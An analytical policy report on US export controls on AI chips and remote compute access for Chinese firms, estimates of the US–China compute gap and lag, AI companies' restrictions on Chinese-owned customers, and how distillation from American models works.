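A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators and connect them with its own software. Each operator would see a job below the threshold, while the developer would have 2,800 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3. The definition of linked data centres might formally cover this arrangement, but an operator unaware of the other three would probably lack the required knowledge. Training over slow connections is less efficient, though researchers have developed methods in which distant clusters exchange results only every few hundred steps. Splitting the work reduces efficiency very little for experiments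 and for serving customers.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer of a data centre separately or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering access by Chinese-headquartered "companies", while Wiley refers to access by "an entity". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, one site could serve ten unrelated Chinese firms with 700 H100s each. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how to add up compute to be important subjects for public comments.

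Hidden parent companies are a more familiar problem. One of the companies that BIS blacklisted in November, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), but its name doesn't show the connection. A careful data-centre operator can trace such a subsidiary through company registers. A start-up with Chinese founders and investors is harder to screen if it has a real headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, because it may fall outside the test.

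Most operators are not American, and BIS cannot easily inspect their records or make them pay a fine. Its main leverage is their desire to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips. That leverage should work well on a growing company with a reputation to protect, but badly on a shell company that already has the chips it needs. In the five newly listed countries, BIS can at least examine most buyers before the chips arrive. In Japan and most of Europe, exporters don't need a licence based on destination, so the rule depends on what sellers know and report, and Chinese demand may move there.

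The rule also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, since chips that stay in the country have not been exported and the summary of the rule refers to "overseas" data centres. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, the administration deliberately steers Chinese demand to the large American cloud companies, where officials could monitor it more closely. Lawmakers who want authority over remote access itself have proposed the Remote Access Security Act.

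BIS has also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers. If BIS is right, it could penalise companies for past shipments. It calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and describes the old licence requirement as covering chips exported "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. On a broad reading, that could include chips a Malaysian company bought to serve a single Chinese client. Operators can reply that BIS told the industry in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was outside its rules.

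The operators seem to have the better argument if they owned the chips and rented them to several customers. Their case is weaker if the Chinese client chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them, because the operator might then be the owner in name only. The uncertainty could also discourage operators from using the 90-day period, because applying for a licence means telling BIS what they have been doing.

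### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, was one of the region's largest buyers of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, more than the $7.5 billion in shipments mentioned earlier.

The Commerce and Justice departments described the history of their investigation into Megaspeed in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which ChinaTechNews summarises. They opened it in 2024, after signs that the company might have routed restricted chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time.

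Little happened in public for the next seventeen months. The reported pause came after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. That timing does not prove that Nvidia caused the pause, but the company had an obvious interest in the outcome, since an adverse finding could have exposed its own sales to scrutiny. Rhodium Group also describes reports that the Commerce Department held up a blacklisting for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for one.

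On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and can expect a refusal. BIS may list a company for taking part in harmful activity or for posing a significant risk of doing so, and it listed these seven because of the risk. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reported that American and Singaporean investigations were still open the day after the filing.

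The public record leaves two possibilities open. Megaspeed may have sent restricted chips into China without a licence, which would have broken rules that had been in force for years. Or the chips may have stayed in Johor while Alibaba used them remotely, in which case much of the business may have been lawful until November 2026. BIS's stated concern, diversion to "unauthorized end uses or end users", could refer to either.

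Nvidia had already cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, so the listing came late as a way to stop new purchases. It does not remove chips that are already installed, but it makes repairs, spare parts and American software harder to get, and it serves as a warning to other companies against dealing with the seven.

### How data centres and governments responded

Within a day of the listing, Malaysia advised data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide services to them, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This advice could do more than the listing itself to put the installed chips out of use, because servers can't run without a building, power and cooling. However, it applies only to the seven companies, not to Chinese customers in general.

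Malaysia has strong reasons both to cooperate with the United States and to keep its Chinese customers. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. But Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders are reassessing projects that count on Chinese demand. Further restrictions may follow, since American lawmakers want to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

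Operators began looking for new customers almost at once. Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute, which publishes an index of rental prices, as saying that Asian data centres with spare capacity are "trying to broker it into the US". On that index, the price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but it is small, and some of it may have come before BIS announced the rule on 15 November.

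If American companies take over the leases, the rule will widen the compute gap by increasing their compute as well as reducing Chinese companies' compute. It is too early to say how many Chinese customers will have to leave, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case and could approve much of the existing business.

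## How a shortage of computing power becomes a delay

A Chinese developer that loses rented or smuggled chips still has its researchers, data and existing models. The loss delays it only if those chips would have helped it make its next models better or release them sooner, which depends on what it was using them for.

### What a developer gives up

The largest single computing job in developing a model is often pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. With half the chips, a developer can run the same job for twice as long or train a smaller model on less data. Either choice is a disadvantage when competitors release better models every few months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and cites experts who think a training run could need millions by 2030.

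In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises on tasks such as fixing software bugs. Most of the compute goes into generating many attempts at each task, so a developer with fewer chips gives its model less practice. This stage can add a lot of capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared three OpenAI models that predicted text almost equally well after pretraining. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, and Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning.

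Researchers also need chips for experiments, because most ideas for improving a model fail and the only way to find out which ones work is to try them. A developer that runs fewer experiments finds fewer improvements, so all its later models are worse than they would have been.

Finally, serving customers takes compute every hour of the day, so a developer short of compute can serve fewer customers, earns less, and has less to spend on chips. Releasing open-weight models partly avoids this problem, since any cloud company can host them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread. The developer may earn little from copies that other companies host, but it doesn't need chips to run them.

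### What Chinese developers say limits them

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who argues for tight export controls, says leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. These executives know their own business, but a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for being behind, and a general complaint does not show which use of compute the shortage limits most.

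Z.AI has been more specific, partly because it is listed in Hong Kong and has to explain its results to investors. On a call in August 2026, its founder Tang Jie answered critics who said that the company kept its models small and only worked on the stages after pretraining. He said that blindly adding parameters brings limited gains when compute is limited and Chinese training data amounts to about 30 to 50 trillion tokens (fragments of words). 吕 reported in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026) that Z.AI had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3 and spent a month expanding reinforcement learning. Tang was defending his strategy, so he may have described as a choice something the company had to do.

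A shortage of compute also limited Z.AI's sales. Its revenue from API and platform services still grew more than 27-fold in the first half of 2026, to 825 million yuan. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*, reports that the shortage had constrained growth earlier in the year, until new financing eased it. Z.AI then raised its year-end target for annual recurring revenue by 25%, to $3 billion.

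If financing could ease the bottleneck, part of the shortage was a lack of money. Z.AI lost 2.07 billion yuan in those six months on total revenue of 954 million, and would have struggled to buy all the compute it wanted even without export controls. The controls probably made that compute scarcer and more expensive. Since the November rule, the same money may also buy less compute. *智谱2026上半年超去年全年营收，不及市场预期凸显竞争压力* (吕, 2026) reports that compute was still limiting supply across the industry in September.

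For Moonshot AI, the main worry seems to be training, since people familiar with the company expect longer gaps between its major releases if it loses its overseas chips. The White House has said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

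The best-documented limit is on serving customers, followed by the limit on large training runs at companies that depend on foreign data centres. There is very little public evidence about experiments, but this doesn't show that Chinese researchers have enough compute for them, because companies have no reason to announce the experiments they could not run. A developer can move chips between uses. Z.AI says it serves customers using Chinese-made chips at a scale of 100,000, which presumably frees some of its American ones for training.

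### How large the compute gap is

Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which it calls the compute gap, under two policies. For each policy, it considered both a slow and a fast expansion of Chinese chip production.

With strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no more H200 sales, the gap in 2027 is 12 instead of 6. In 2030 it is 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or 5 if it grows fast. Under a transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. The gap then peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 with slow Chinese production or 3 with fast production. This policy also depends on closing the unofficial routes, which is probably why its peak is slightly above 6.

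Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is something between the two policies, because it expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep the United States from committing to either.

The results for 2030 depend heavily on whether American policy affects Chinese chip production. If it doesn't, strict enforcement produces a larger gap than the transactional policy, 17 against 5 if Chinese production is slow and 5 against 3 if it is fast. But if Jensen Huang is right that tight controls push China to build its own chips faster, it may be more relevant to compare strict enforcement and fast production with the transactional policy and slow production. The gap is 5 in both cases.

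The ratio also counts American compute by location but Chinese compute by user. A chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents therefore counts on both sides, while a chip in Norway that an American company uses counts on neither.

Other published estimates are much higher or lower, mostly because they measure different things:

- **New chips only.** The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's B300, the ratio would be less than 4.
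- **Chinese production only.** CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on aggressive assumptions about its output. Feith cites a lower range for 2026, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s.
- **Share of the world total.** The United States has 74% of the world's compute according to a White House report, which Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites. China can have at most the other 26%, so the ratio must be at least 2.8.

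Rhodium Group's figure for 2027 is far below 31 because it includes chips from earlier years and chips that Chinese firms rent or smuggle. IFP found that developers have kept using earlier generations of chips for frontier training for roughly four years, so even a perfect ban would take years to have its full effect.

All these estimates depend heavily on how many chips were smuggled into China. The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there (Nanos, Patel, Sherman et al., 2026, *No Red Flags*). At roughly a megawatt for every 758 H100s, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s were smuggled through 2025. SemiAnalysis may be counting later shipments and newer chips, but if its figure is right, China probably has more compute than many estimates assume.

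### Converting the gap into months

A simple model can roughly estimate the delay that a compute gap causes. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability r-fold each year, and developers in both countries increase their training compute k-fold each year. "Effective compute", meaning actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, then grows rk-fold each year.

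Now suppose a Chinese developer has the same algorithms as an American one but only 1/g of the compute. It will match today's American model when its effective compute has grown g-fold. If this takes L years:

(rk)^L = g, so L = ln(g) / ln(rk)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that r is about 6. The table uses that value, first with training runs that stay the same size (k = 1) and then with runs assumed to triple in size each year (k = 3).

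| Compute gap (g) | Rhodium Group scenario | Lag if k = 1 (months) | Lag if k = 3 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030, transactional, fast Chinese production | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 2030, transactional and slow, or strict and fast | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 2027, without strict enforcement | 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 2027, transactional | 13 | 8 |
| 12 | 2027, strict enforcement | 17 | 10 |
| 17 | 2030, strict, slow Chinese production | 19 | 12 |

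Doubling the gap always adds the same delay, about five months if k = 1 and three if k = 3. On this model, strict enforcement in 2027 would therefore set Chinese developers back by another three to five months. That is a short delay for a doubling of the compute gap, but it could still matter a lot if AI is improving very quickly.

How reliable is the value of r? Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Llama models, from Meta, to see how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same. The average slope was 0.168 units of capability for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The best models were improving by about 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute explained, so the annual gain from algorithms is:

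e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Each family contained only four models, and the three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. With k = 3 and a twelvefold gap, the lag would be more than two years at the bottom of that range and six months at the top. The authors also tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms, rather than the most capable ones, and got a central estimate of 9.

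The essay *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that progress might be much faster for a developer that is catching up. With r = 60, the lag for a twelvefold gap would fall to six or seven months. One commenter objected that the high figure depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to match later with less compute. Chinese developers are mostly trying to match Claude, GPT and Gemini, so the lower estimates of r seem more relevant.

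As for k, Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total. Together with their slope, this implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which gives lags of seven and nine months for gaps of 6 and 12. McGuire similarly judges that China is six to eight months behind. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the parameters are so uncertain that the model could fit many different lags.

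### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is how each country divides its compute. Developers compete as companies, but a national total also includes chips that run shopping recommendations or ordinary business software. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

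Suppose the national gap is 6 and the leading American developer uses 10% of American compute. If the leading Chinese developer uses 20% of Chinese compute, the gap between the two companies is 3, and the lag with k = 1 is 7 months instead of 12. If the Chinese developer uses 5%, the gap is 12 and the lag is 17 months. The Chinese government could therefore gain as much by concentrating the country's chips in one company as it would lose from strict American enforcement, although that company's Chinese competitors would suffer.

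How each company divides its compute matters in the same way, and outsiders can rarely see it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

The formula also assumes that a new method helps large and small training runs equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many methods help more at larger scale. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A developer with less compute would then benefit less from the same method, and the true lag would be longer than the formula gives.

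Distillation can shorten the delay. McGuire, who favours cutting China off from American compute, says it lets Chinese companies skip a significant part of the training process. They still need chips for the rest and for serving customers.

### Whether algorithms matter more than chips

Some people think this approach overrates hardware. The argument became popular in early 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 with a fraction of the compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how people used this success to argue that frontier AI no longer required huge numbers of advanced chips.

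The argument now has support from Anthropic, a leading American developer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some record-setting ones, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic wants strict chip controls, so it had no obvious reason to play down the importance of compute.

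China has far more chips than a run of that size requires. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so about 29,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in that time. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025, and 29,000 is about 1.5% of that. China's total supply of chips therefore can't be what prevents a Chinese company from carrying out a training run as large as most of Anthropic's. A particular company may still be unable to get 29,000 good chips in one place.

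The word "most" is an important caveat. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. An Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a final training run is only part of what developing a model takes. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

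Better algorithms also help developers with many chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a more efficient method lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. If both countries have the method, the one with twelve times the compute remains just as far ahead in capability on any given day. A higher r shortens the lag in months only because each month then brings more progress.

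The main reply to the objection is that finding better algorithms itself takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. He argues that AI's share is less than half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its researchers.

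With equal labour and one sixth of the research compute, a Chinese developer would progress at 6^(−0.45), or about 45%, of the American rate. With one twelfth of the compute, it would progress at about 33%. These figures may overstate China's progress, because labour in the model includes AI agents, which also need chips. But scarcity may also lead researchers to look harder for efficient methods. One analyst told Osmonbekov that this had happened in China.

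With r = 6 and k = 1, if Chinese developers had to discover everything themselves at 45% of the American rate, they would fall behind by more than six months every year. But McGuire says China is not falling further behind. The most likely explanation is that many American methods reach Chinese developers through published papers, former employees and distillation, or that Chinese researchers are discovering more on their own than the model predicts.

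American companies are trying to limit this spread. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If such secrecy works, Chinese developers will fall further behind than the formula implies, because they will have worse algorithms as well as fewer chips.

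## How AI companies decide who may use their models

American AI companies can generally choose their customers. The chip controls make the limits these companies set more important, because a Chinese company that queries an American model benefits from hardware it may be unable to buy.

### From country lists to account bans

The simplest restriction is a list of supported countries. OpenAI's list had 188 countries and regions in June 2024, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* explains that the list left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A developer can block requests that appear to come from an unlisted place, but a request's apparent origin is weak evidence of who sent it.

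Payment and identity checks give the developer more information about a customer. Anthropic accepts only certain billing locations and tells customers that their billing address must match their card's country of origin. It can also check the identity of users who connect from an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can pass all these checks honestly, because it has a real office, a local bank account and local staff. To exclude it, the developer has to ask who owns it.

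Many businesses buy access to models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft and never deal with the developer, so the developer has to pass its limits on by contract. Anthropic (2024) required customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud to use it only in supported countries. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now covers everyone who uses Claude through a cloud provider, an authorised reseller or another company's product, and forbids customers from giving access to anyone the regional policy excludes. These limits are harder to enforce because the cloud company usually holds the account and billing records.

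If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow down or suspend the service, or close the account. Its policy forbids banned customers from returning through a different account, but Anthropic may take time to detect a new account under another name.

### OpenAI's cut-off in 2024

OpenAI had never officially served China, but it enforced this restriction lightly until mid-2024, according to a Securities Times report cited in *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. That June, it told developers in a letter that it had detected API traffic from an unsupported region and would take "additional measures" from 9 July, as quoted in Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*.

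No government had ordered OpenAI to block API access in China, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. China already blocked ChatGPT, and developers had been using the API to get around that. Two weeks before OpenAI's block began, developers who ran their programs on servers abroad told Caixin that they saw no immediate effect.

OpenAI's models also remained available through Microsoft, which sells them on its Azure cloud under its own contracts. Microsoft said eligible customers in China could keep using models hosted in data centres outside the country. The cut-off therefore probably hurt start-ups and individual programmers more than large companies, which could more easily get an Azure contract.

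Chinese developers competed for OpenAI's stranded customers within a day or so. Baidu offered 50 million free tokens, plus as many as the customer had been using at OpenAI. Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million, and Zhipu AI offered 50 million for its best model and 100 million for a cheaper one. These amounts are enough to test a product but would not run a popular one for long. Baidu also advertised free migration but charged for further training and custom development, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). Nearly ten other companies made similar offers, including the speech-recognition company iFlytek and Moonshot AI.

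### Anthropic's ownership rule

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies that are controlled, through their ownership, from regions where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, this was the first time a provider had cut off customers because of their corporate ownership.

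"Indirectly" is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software company in Ireland. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company's economic share of the Irish one:

80% × 60% = 48%

On that calculation, the Irish company is below the limit and can use Claude. But the Shenzhen company can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can outvote everyone else at the Irish company. If the test follows control from one layer to the next, the Irish company is 60% owned by a Chinese-controlled company and cannot use Claude.

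Anthropic did not say which calculation it uses. The second fits the announcement better, because the stated concern is control and the 50% figure is only one example of it. The US Treasury also uses the second calculation for indirect ownership when it applies financial sanctions.

Anthropic restated the rule in a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. The restriction now applies to an organisation if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there own a majority of it or control it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called this a clarification, but because the rule mentions people as well as organisations, it now clearly bars a Singapore start-up whose majority owner lives in Beijing. BIS's test for rented chips may not cover such a company. Anthropic's rule also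 shuts out Russian-controlled organisations, including those that use cloud platforms, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026).

Anthropic still has to find out who owns its customers. That is easy for a listed company but much harder for a private one whose shareholders are holding companies in places that keep ownership records secret.

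### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft allow

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military ties (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), the sales were legal because export controls applied to particular entities and locations, and Singapore was not restricted.

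OpenAI said it does not offer its models directly in China but lets Chinese-owned companies use them where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. It had cut off users linked to Alibaba the month before on suspicion of distillation. Google said it offered its AI products in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that prohibit distillation, and that limits based on geography alone are easy to get around. Both statements appear in InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026).

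OpenAI therefore relies mostly on rules about what customers do, while Anthropic also restricts who can be a customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not restrict customers based on who owns them. They prohibit customers from using OpenAI's models to prepare training data, practice tasks or feedback for a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's own. Within those limits, they expressly allow research, software development and model testing. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could apparently use an OpenAI model to write much of the software its researchers need, as long as it did not use the model's output in training.

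The same update requires companies to get OpenAI's approval before giving others direct access to its models. This includes services that route requests to several developers' models. The companies must also investigate suspected violations, which shifts some of the customer screening to them.

Who may use a model through Microsoft depends on which company made it. Microsoft's Claude customers have to follow Anthropic's rules as well as Microsoft's. In 2024, Microsoft was more permissive with OpenAI's models than OpenAI was, but there is little public information about which Chinese customers it serves now.

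### Continued use of Claude in China

Employees of large Chinese companies kept using Claude after the ownership rule took effect. Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, gave staff corporate Claude accounts through its Singapore business, according to people familiar with the matter cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did not provide access itself, but five employees said it reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure among the cloud services Chinese companies used.

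This use broke Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law, according to Carlini's *Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing*. Anthropic responded in mid-2026 with more identity checks, payment restrictions and closer monitoring of where users appeared to be. The monitoring led Alibaba to ban its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, after reports that the tool was checking whether users were in China (Hale, 2026, *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*). The ban suggests that some Alibaba employees had been using it.

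Smaller customers buy from resellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* (2026) describes an office building in Beijing's university district where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Resellers were still operating there in October, more than a year after the ownership rule. After the November update, some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts when they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. These reports are anecdotal, but they suggest enforcement is uneven.

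This evidence shows that demand is strong and that some users get around the restriction, but it is not enough to estimate how much use the restriction prevents, because companies that gave up on Claude have no reason to tell reporters.

### What access is worth to a Chinese company

Some Chinese companies want to use an American model in a product they sell, such as a customer-service chatbot. Many of the developers that OpenAI cut off in 2024 were using its models this way. These companies are the easiest to exclude, because they need a reliable connection to the model and usually want to advertise their products. But excluding them does little to slow frontier development, because they can switch to a Chinese model and most were never going to train a frontier model themselves.

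An American coding assistant matters more to a company that trains AI models than to one that doesn't. Researchers who train models spend much of their time writing and debugging the software that runs their experiments, and a better assistant lets them try more ideas. The benefit depends on how much better the American assistant is than the best alternative available to them.

The model of research progress from the previous section, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, gives a rough idea of the size. Suppose Claude makes a Chinese developer's researchers 20% more productive than they would be with the best Chinese assistant. The 20% is only an assumption. Progress then rises by a factor of:

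1.2^0.55 ≈ 1.11

The developer would need about 25% more research compute to get the same 11% gain. That is a large benefit for the price of some subscriptions. Running a Chinese assistant instead would use some of the developer's own scarce chips.

Coding help is also hard to police. An engineer at ByteDance fixing a training program looks much like an engineer at a bank fixing a payments program, and each sends a modest number of requests. The third use, collecting a model's answers as training data, usually takes far more requests, so the provider is more likely to notice it.

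### Whether refusing customers creates rivals

Critics argue that an American company that turns away Chinese customers loses revenue to Chinese competitors. In *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, Zhang (2024) made this case in the state-run China Daily on the day OpenAI's block began, and predicted that the block might push Chinese companies to innovate more. Within hours of Anthropic announcing its ownership rule, Zhipu released a kit for moving from Claude to Zhipu's own model. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) applied the argument to the rest of the world after the US government briefly restricted two Claude models in June 2026.

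Barring Chinese-owned entities had a modest direct cost for Anthropic. An executive put it in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $100 million to $300 million would be 2% to 6% of it.

The sales Anthropic lost would matter much more to a Chinese competitor. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, had revenue of only about $135 million in the first half of 2026. If even half of those lost sales had gone to Z.AI, it could have spent noticeably more on chips and researchers. But nobody has published figures on where the customers went, and those with foreign subsidiaries could also go to OpenAI or Google.

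The claim that these refusals created China's AI industry is much weaker. Alibaba released its first large language model in April 2023, more than a year before OpenAI's block. China's government already protected its developers from ChatGPT, so they would not have competed with OpenAI in an open market even if OpenAI had allowed access. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in AI, expected Anthropic's rule to have only a modest immediate commercial effect, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

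Anthropic's stated reasons also vary in strength. It argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, but customers never receive Claude's weights, so they could hand over only Claude's answers and whatever they had built with them. The concern about helping rival developers is more convincing, because a good coding assistant or a source of training data could plausibly shorten China's delay. This is also the reason that best serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Giving up sales is some evidence that the company believes its security argument, though a company might also give up a little revenue now to have weaker competitors later.

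The more practical objection is that Anthropic is acting alone. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary can use an OpenAI model that is nearly as good at programming, losing Claude leaves it only slightly worse off. OpenAI can reply that a customer with a contract is easier to monitor than one hidden behind a reseller. That argument is reasonable for distillation, which leaves a pattern in the requests, but less persuasive for coding help, because OpenAI allows software development and cannot easily see what the finished software is for.

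## Training on the outputs of American models

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer short of chips benefit from computing that someone else has already done. American developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Several Chinese developers also use it on American models, against the terms of service and often through fake accounts. There is strong evidence that they do this on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much of their progress comes from it.

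### How distillation works

The developer first chooses prompts. The best ones are tasks that the stronger model (the "teacher") can usually do and the new model (the "student") usually can't, in areas where the developer wants the student to improve, such as fixing bugs in large programs.

The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the responses. The reasoning the teacher generates before answering is even more useful than the final answers, because the student can learn from it how to break up a problem, check a result and abandon a bad approach. American developers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning, so much of the dispute is about attempts to recover the full version.

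The developer then filters the teacher model's answers, since even a good one makes mistakes. It can check maths answers against known solutions, run code against tests, and use a model to score responses to questions that have no single right answer.

Finally, the developer trains the student to reproduce the remaining text, one token at a time. For each example, training reduces this quantity:

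loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the student assigned to the token that the teacher produced. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is much better suited to the task. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token, whereas an API customer usually sees only the tokens the teacher produced.

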